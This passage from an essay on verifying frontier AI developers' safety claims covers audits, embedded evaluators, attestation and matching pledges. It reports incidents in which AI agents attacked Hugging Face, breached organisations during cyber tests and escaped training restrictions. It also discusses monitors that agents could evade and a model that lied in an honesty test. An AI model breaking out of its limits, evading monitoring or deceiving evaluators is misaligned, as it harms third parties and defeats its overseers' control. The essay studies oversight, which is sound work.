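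The public documents can also be limited in what they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for both SB 53 and the EU Code, covers models that the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

Anthropic wrote a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the watchdog group The Midas Project. She describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She says the policy, which contains Anthropic's promises about rivals, is not legally binding. She also doubts that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter such rich companies.

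### What stays hidden

Rivals know least about models that a developer has not released. The Indian Express reports that the Anthropic models behind the acceleration METR measured were all internal. Employees who used the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but a competitor would still want to know about a jump of that size.

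Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could validly argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding the recent internal models made that argument untenable and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. Competitors know this because Anthropic let METR publish it. They have no equivalent figure for most other developers.

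Developers also say little about how they protect their weights. About two of the more than 100 pages in Anthropic's February Risk Report cover the subject. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. A company with excellent security and one with mediocre security could both publish that list. OpenAI also cites SOC 2 evaluations, standard outside audits of how a company handles data, but these do not establish whether a capable state could steal the weights.

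Monitoring is hard to judge for a similar reason. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to switch it off. It described the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That was sensible, since a model that learned about the weaknesses during training might exploit them, but it leaves rivals unable to tell how serious the weaknesses are.

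Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions in METR's November report make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by repeating the reason Anthropic had given METR, that the redacted details could speed up other developers. He also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

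His argument is a reasonable case for withholding research methods. It applies much less to the number of people working on safety or the computing power they get, because a rival could hardly use those totals to build a better model. Yet developers seldom publish figures that outsiders could compare. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Outsiders had to rely on leaks to learn whether it kept that promise. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received the computing power.

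### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Accidents help show how much outsiders can see, because the date of an accident can be compared with the date others learned of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered the incident on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published detailed accounts on 26 August.

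Honesty from OpenAI would not have helped its rivals during that first week, because OpenAI did not know about the accident either. A developer can only report what its own monitoring finds. The victim noticed this accident first, but there would have been no outside victim to notice one that stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

Anthropic's case took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Anyone who assessed Anthropic's safeguards in May or June would have missed a serious failure, even though Anthropic publishes more about its risks than perhaps any other company.

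The next disclosure was quicker. An OpenAI agent escaped the restrictions on a training run on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI had reported it by 25 September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) connects that escape with the pause in training that OpenAI later cited as evidence of what a developer loses by acting alone.

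The number of incidents a developer has disclosed is a poor measure of its safety. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for failures and published them. A company that looked less carefully would have fewer to disclose, and its rivals could not tell whether it was safer.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

A rival's framework is better evidence if the rival usually does what it says it will do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that measure.

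Those zeros show that rivals had almost no information about one of the most important safeguards, the protection of model weights. Some of the 11 companies may still have protected their weights well, since a company with strong but secret protections would also score zero.

Gallagher examined individual cases instead of giving scores. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cybersecurity capability. She read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI mentioned activating safeguards in the introduction to the model's safety report, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test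 for. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

The same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Google's evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used that model for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of its predecessor.

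The xAI case is the clearest because the company set a numerical limit. A week after publishing a 50 per cent limit on lying in an honesty test, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see the discrepancy without inside access.

Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stronger rules and looks for violations, so a rival cannot learn from her cases how often companies keep their word. The cases do suggest which promises a rival can check. Outsiders could compare xAI's score with its threshold, but they learned of OpenAI's possible lapse because OpenAI disclosed it. Their conclusion about Google is still only an inference. Anthropic publishes an account of how it is meeting its own voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, but this too is a self-assessment.

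### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Eight days before it complained about not knowing rivals' standards, OpenAI tried to give the industry a measure it could compare. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures perplexity by having a model predict each token (a word or part of a word) of a text held back from its training. Better predictions mean lower perplexity.

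Pachocki gives the logarithm of the result as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and the recent model's to a choice among 2.1.

Pachocki tracks such small changes because they have accompanied enormous differences in what models can do. Ordinary tests stop being informative once models pass them, and nobody can write a test for an unexpected ability. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

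The figures are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 90 units, but one developer's method divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 120. The first model scores 0.90 per token and the second 0.75. The difference in tokens alone thus produces a gap about as large as the one between GPT-4 and the recent mathematics model on OpenAI's scale. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests correcting for this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead.

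It would not correct for different texts. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which its rivals do not have. Microsoft is an exception because OpenAI let it test its MAI-2 model on the same code. Microsoft also divides text as OpenAI does, so MAI-2's score of 0.819 is directly comparable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Suleyman placing MAI-2 close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

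Even a comparable score leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. A developer that relied on perplexity during those years would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress.

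Outsiders also cannot check the numbers. Microsoft tested its own model on OpenAI's code, which confirms nothing about OpenAI's models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement, but he cannot tell without the underlying data. Honesty would matter more if the industry adopted a limit, because a company that might now want to publish a low score to impress customers and investors would then have a reason to publish a high one. It could raise its score by choosing a text that is harder to predict.

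Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so. He also pointed out that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky. Its silence until then is therefore only weak evidence that it has something to hide.

The November proposals also leave open who would verify compliance. Reuters, as relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), noted that Pachocki did not specify who would verify that developers had met the safety milestone. Constantin found the same gap in the statement of 30 November, in which OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A rival cannot work that out from a perplexity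 score.

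## How could outside verification show what rivals are doing?

A developer that wants its rivals to believe a safety claim has to let someone else check it, then share the result without revealing anything a competitor or thief could use. Much of the thinking about how to do this goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, wrote with dozens of co-authors. The paper argues that outsiders cannot check principles such as "we develop AI responsibly", so developers should instead make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for evidence and argument to show how likely they are to be true.

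The paper proposed ways to support such claims through institutions (outside audits and shared accident reports), software (records of how a developer built and used a system) and hardware (secure chips and exact measurement of computing power). These include most methods that developers now use or discuss.

### Following one claim to a rival's pledge

Suppose OpenAI announced that it monitors every AI agent inside the company that can run code, open files or browse the web. Anthropic might then have to respond under its upleveling clause, which applies when there is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its own monitoring did not cover all use of agents.

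The announcement is too vague to check. "Deployment" may or may not include training and testing, where several of the year's accidents happened. "Monitors" could mean that software blocks dangerous actions or reads the record afterwards. Anthropic describes these two functions separately in its August Risk Report. A checkable claim would be that from 1 September to 30 November, OpenAI recorded everything its tool-using agents did, including in training and tests, and an automated monitor reviewed each record within 24 hours.

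OpenAI would then have to produce evidence, and the hard part would be showing that the evidence covers everything. Logs show only what the company recorded, so a checker needs a second source, such as computing bills, to find what is missing. If the bills show that agents used 1,000 hours of computing time and the logs account for only 950, someone has to explain the other 50.

Even a company that is looking hard can miss records, and preparing for an outside check can bring them to light, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models did, for cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to check, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in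 from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The checker therefore needs access to more than the records OpenAI selects. It should be able to see the full list of running systems, question the engineers, and start an agent without warning to test whether the monitor detects it.

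An outside verifier can't examine everything, so it has to take samples. Suppose it picks 300 of 10,000 deployments at random. If 1 per cent of the deployments are unmonitored, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are, the chance is about 26 per cent, so a company with that smaller gap would pass 74 per cent of the time. If a rival initially thought that complete coverage and the smaller gap were equally likely, a pass would make it only 57 per cent sure that coverage was complete. That is less than the two-thirds confidence a developer needed to have in its rival in the earlier stag-hunt example.

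Even if a company leaves only ten of its 10,000 agents unmonitored, those ten could be running on its most capable model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. A sensible checker would examine every deployment of the strongest models and only a sample of the others.

The checker must also be competent enough to notice when an agent is hiding something, and independent enough to report it. It should report both whether the monitor is switched on and whether it works. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities there too. OpenAI's claim could therefore be true even if a clever agent could evade the monitor.

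Finally, the finding has to reach Anthropic. The checker could publish the exact claim, the period it covers, the method and any exceptions, while keeping the logs and the list of vulnerabilities private. Anthropic would still have to decide whether it could match the protection at comparable cost. OpenAI has put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If the checker confirmed that figure too, Anthropic would have most of what it needs to apply the upleveling clause. If the checker reported only on coverage, Anthropic could truthfully say it didn't know whether the cost condition held.

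So a developer that hopes to trigger a rival's pledge should write its claim and the checker's instructions with that pledge's wording in mind. The matching clause would require far more evidence than this one finding, because it compares the overall precautions of every close rival.

### Outside reviews of a risk report

Anthropic's policy describes the most developed version of a written review. Anthropic gives the reviewers a private copy of its Risk Report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, but together they see the whole report. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, not material that is merely sensitive.

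Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to be aligned. Their organisation and the people involved must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those people and their superiors must have no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose success doesn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic chooses the reviewers itself, with the Trust's approval.

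The outside reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether those redactions affect any disagreement. They must keep confidential matters, such as a model's architecture, cost and size, out of their comments. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

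These terms are better suited to testing an argument than to testing the facts behind it. Anthropic promises the private report and expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise access to the systems the report describes. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early trial of this kind of review, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, but the reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. They warned that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

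A review can also improve the report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, then reviewed a revised draft in March. It published both reviews with an account of how they differed, and did the same with the first Risk Report in May. In both cases, METR expected the public version to change in line with the new draft, so a rival could see some of the changes that the reviewers' questions had led to.

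Not every review has followed the policy's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gave METR's opinion of how the August report treated misaligned models. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

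A veto makes it hard to interpret the absence of a review, though it doesn't make a favourable review dishonest. It would do more harm if a company hired several reviewers and published only the best result. The stricter assessor in the earlier example passes 90 per cent of careful companies and 30 per cent of hasty ones, so one pass raises the probability that a company is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. If a company could ask three such assessors independently and publish a single pass, about 66 per cent of hasty companies would get at least one (1 − 0.7³). The published pass would then raise the probability from 50 to only 60 per cent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but a rival should want to know how many reviews a company commissioned.

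### Procedural checks and reports from staff

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, or that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. The review does not cover whether the report was right or whether the safeguards work, because the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

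Pledges that depend on competitors work only if companies expect each other to keep them. A record that a company has followed its procedures gives rivals some evidence that it will keep its pledges, but Anthropic hasn't promised to publish the results of the review. Appendix A, which contains its pledges about rivals, is mostly about what Anthropic will do under certain conditions, so a reviewer who checked only procedures might never examine it.

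Employees know things that an outsider who visits once a year would not find. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and gives them more than one person to report to. It promises to investigate reports, protect the staff who make them from retaliation, and update the Board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks.

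The 200 people with the full Risk Report could be a real check on false statements. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a falsehood, the chance that at least one would object would be about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But colleagues aren't independent, because they hear the same explanations, may own the same shares, and may each assume that somebody else would have noticed.

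Rivals would usually not learn of an objection. Anthropic must tell its Board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it is not required to tell the public. A whistleblower who goes public could give OpenAI evidence of a rival's carelessness, on which its downward clause depends. A careless company is unlikely to volunteer such evidence to an auditor. A lack of public complaints is much weaker evidence that a company is careful, so it helps little with Anthropic's matching clause.

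### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees this role, and OpenAI has pledged to have embedded evaluators too. The METR team has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

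The right to publish was harder to settle than access to desks and computers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to a person familiar with them. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

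Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. The terms have varied a good deal even for METR:

| Work | What the evaluators could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's review of the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons (lowest tier) | A narrow subject | Must approve publication |
| METR's October review on misalignment | The internal Risk Report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
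| METR's November reports on AI research | Internal data, results from unreleased models, staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information; METR could say that it had and whether this mattered |
| METR's embedded team (highest tier) | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; may require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, which METR may criticise |

The embedded team is well placed to check a claim like the one about monitoring because it can ask an engineer about a system that no report mentions and follow up the next day. A reviewer who has only the written report can also send follow-up questions, but is not guaranteed access to the company's systems to check the answers.

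The team's small size limits what it can verify. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while some areas go unreviewed. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people could probably determine whether one monitoring system covers every agent, but they would struggle to vouch for a company's overall precautions, and Anthropic's matching clause depends on comparing those.

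METR doesn't appear to have published a report from the embedded team by early December. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that the eventual report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Sam McCandlish explained in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the November reports on AI research came from a separate project that began earlier.

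### What METR's deep access produced

That earlier project ran from 12 August to 29 October and is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn with this much access. Its headline estimate, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR estimated that AI accounts for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, but warned that this figure was also very uncertain.

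METR also treated employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could not confidently rule out a major bottleneck ahead, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the project.

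The work seems to have changed the investigators' minds. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, since he thought the public evidence already pointed to it. If specialists had to look inside the company to be convinced, a rival is unlikely to reach the same conclusion by reading system cards.

The published version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that convinced METR. Anthropic's redactions removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other evidence. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings. Infobae says METR acknowledges that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement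 more than is ideal.

METR's terms gave it a modest right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, so readers didn't have to rely on trust alone. They can tell when key evidence is missing, even without knowing what it is. This right is worth including in any agreement between a developer and an assessor, because readers who couldn't tell a complete report from a censored one would have to treat both with suspicion.

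The same project let METR state publicly where it disagreed with Anthropic's August Risk Report. But METR's doubts about whether the models of 15 July were still below the early warning threshold became public only on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, according to dates given by The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. A finding this old can still show whether a company reports honestly, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to delay a model next week. The earlier calculation about repeated rounds also suggests that slow findings deter haste least when the race is nearly over.

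Another developer deciding whether to act on a pledge would have learned from METR's report that Anthropic had several strong unreleased models and was speeding up. It could have taken that as good evidence that it did not have a comfortable lead. But it would have learned much less about Anthropic's safeguards, beyond METR's view that the risk from automated research had been low in July. The deepest outside access reported so far therefore produced mainly information about capability, which some of the race models discussed earlier suggest can make close rivals hurry. An equally thorough study of monitoring or of the protection of model weights would be more useful for matching clauses.

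### OpenAI and the first assessment of several companies

OpenAI's outside checks have been narrower but more relevant to safeguards. The three-week attack on its monitoring tested one directly. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and joined Redwood in investigating the Hugging Face attack. A rival could learn from these checks that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses in October and that OpenAI let outsiders look for them. The rival could not tell whether Anthropic's monitoring was better, because the two tests were seven months apart and covered only some of Anthropic's systems.

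To compare companies, someone has to ask them the same questions at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the first serious attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

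This is the closest yet to the evidence Anthropic's matching clause requires, since the clause applies only if *every* close rival can contain catastrophic risk. It still falls well short because it covered one kind of risk in a single month, before the summer's accidents and before several of the models that now matter. The clause would also have no effect if there were a close competitor outside the group of four.

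An assessor that works with several rivals can compare them without showing any of them the others' secrets, which may be the most practical way to do the last step of verification. But it also attracts thieves, who could find several companies' secrets in one place. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it can at least afford better security without charging the companies it assesses.

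### Audits with a stated level of assurance

The main difference between an audit and a review is that an auditor sets out to establish whether a claim is true or a company meets a standard, and says how sure it is. Brundage returned to the subject in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written with a large group of co-authors after he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine a system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them, which is roughly how the better outside assessments work today. At the fourth, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, so that states could rely on it for a treaty.

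The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Rivals need to know the level because the word "audited" can describe almost any kind of check. An audit that depends on the company's good faith can catch honest mistakes, which evidence from 2026 suggests are common, but it can't reassure a competitor that suspects deliberate concealment.

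Graded assurance could also help developers specify what evidence their pledges require. Anthropic acts on "strong" or "clear" evidence and OpenAI on what it can "rigorously confirm", but neither has explained what would be enough. Either could announce that it will accept, for instance, a second-level audit from the past six months as proof of a particular safeguard. Rivals would then know which audit to commission, and the company would find it harder to dismiss good evidence when matching a rival's safeguards became expensive. Each audit would still cover only its own subject, so a strong audit of misuse filters would not show whether model weights were secure.

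### The White House Accord and the audit bills

Auditing also has some political backing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page of voluntary commitments, and the president called the approach "self-policing".

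Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

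The auditor's task is similar to checking the monitoring claim discussed above, and the signatories include most of the developers whose behavior Anthropic and OpenAI would need to know about. But the findings go to the company's own board, so a rival learns only that the company has agreed to be audited and, perhaps, who the auditor is. Even if two favourable reports leaked, they might mean quite different things, because the Accord provides no common auditor or testing method.

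The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to settle on a short summary that every auditor would publish, within the limits antitrust law sets on what competitors may share. The summary would add little cost for companies already paying for an audit. If auditors don't publish one, the Accord may make each company safer but not help any of them trust the others.

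The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Rivals could see which developers were certified, and the legal protection would give companies a reason to seek certification. The value of a certificate as evidence would depend on how strict the certifiers were, particularly if developers could choose among them.

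California's AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This would help a rival decide whether to believe an auditor, but the bill doesn't itself oblige any developer to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 also has audit provisions. Under either bill, an audit would help a competitor only if the competitor could read enough of the auditor's finding to apply its own pledge.

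In November Amodei proposed that federal legislation require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would prevent a company with something to hide from declining, which no voluntary arrangement can do. But if the law sent the results only to a regulator, competitors still couldn't see them, as with today's confidential incident reports.

### Can a chip vouch for a model?

All of these methods require a rival to trust a person or an organisation. Technical attestation would replace part of that trust with cryptography. Some processors have a protected area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and test loaded there, runs the test, and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that a model with this fingerprint received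 this score on this test, without seeing the model's weights.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run common tests on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. The same method can keep the test questions secret from the developer. The method would therefore address both the worry that an assessor might leak the model and the worry that the developer might train on the test.

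The signature doesn't prove that the developer deployed the model that was tested, unless the computers that serve its customers also produce fingerprints. It also can't make a poor test informative. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the chip will still certify that it behaved well.

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next copy. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole training run. But unless the verifier works inside a protected system of the kind just described, it has to see the data and code, which are among developers'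 most closely guarded secrets. The experiments also used models far smaller than today's frontier models.

The hardware is not yet secure against a determined opponent. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that several leading processors use to sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A bank renting servers from a cloud company can tolerate that weakness, but an AI developer that wanted to fool its rivals might own the data center and so have that access. No frontier developer appears to have used attestation to prove a safety claim to a competitor.

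Attestation is also better at proving that something happened than that it didn't. A signed record can show that a certain training run took place on certain chips, but to show that no other run took place, someone would have to account for every large group of chips the rival could use, including any it rents or hasn't disclosed. This limits attestation's use for Anthropic's lead clause, which applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

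## Have developers matched one another's safety measures so far?

Developers have copied each other's safety measures since 2023, though slowly and often in a weaker form. Competition has also led them to weaken some pledges, but there is little evidence that any company did so because a rival had weakened its own. Similar timing is weak evidence that one company was responding to another, because a government deadline or an accident that alarms them all often leads companies to make similar changes within weeks of each other.

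### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and other leading companies "followed suit", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind published its framework after eight months, and Meta took 17 months. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, cites Meta's delay as evidence that any race to the top is slow. Before its framework came out, Meta had already published the weights of several models, including Llama 3.1, and could not recall them.

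A shared deadline explains much of the spread of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. If these three had been copying Anthropic at their own pace, they would hardly have published in the same month. Anthropic's example may still have mattered because it gave governments something concrete to ask for, but METR had proposed the idea before any company adopted it.

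The copied frameworks were also incomplete. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) described the companies' early commitments as often vague, thinly justified and explicitly marked as preliminary. He defended this as the quickest way to develop good practices, provided companies kept revising them. Even in March 2025, not all the frameworks set capability thresholds. The public could check whether a company had published a framework, but not whether the company was following it.

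California's governor signed SB 53 in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*. The law came too late to explain why safety frameworks spread among developers, but it makes the frameworks harder to abandon.

### A promise to match on embedded evaluators

In the clearest case of one company promising to match another, Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Altman promised the same in less than a day, without waiting for evidence that Anthropic would keep its word. He replied that this "is a great idea, and we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

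Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days later. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees; others have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A scope agreed with each assessor |
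| Contact with staff | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Limited, and for Apollo mostly to approved staff |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | After OpenAI removes confidential information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each organisation will do. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks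 a lot like contract work.

He welcomes all of this but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A rival with a matching pledge would probably want to know that more than anything on the list.

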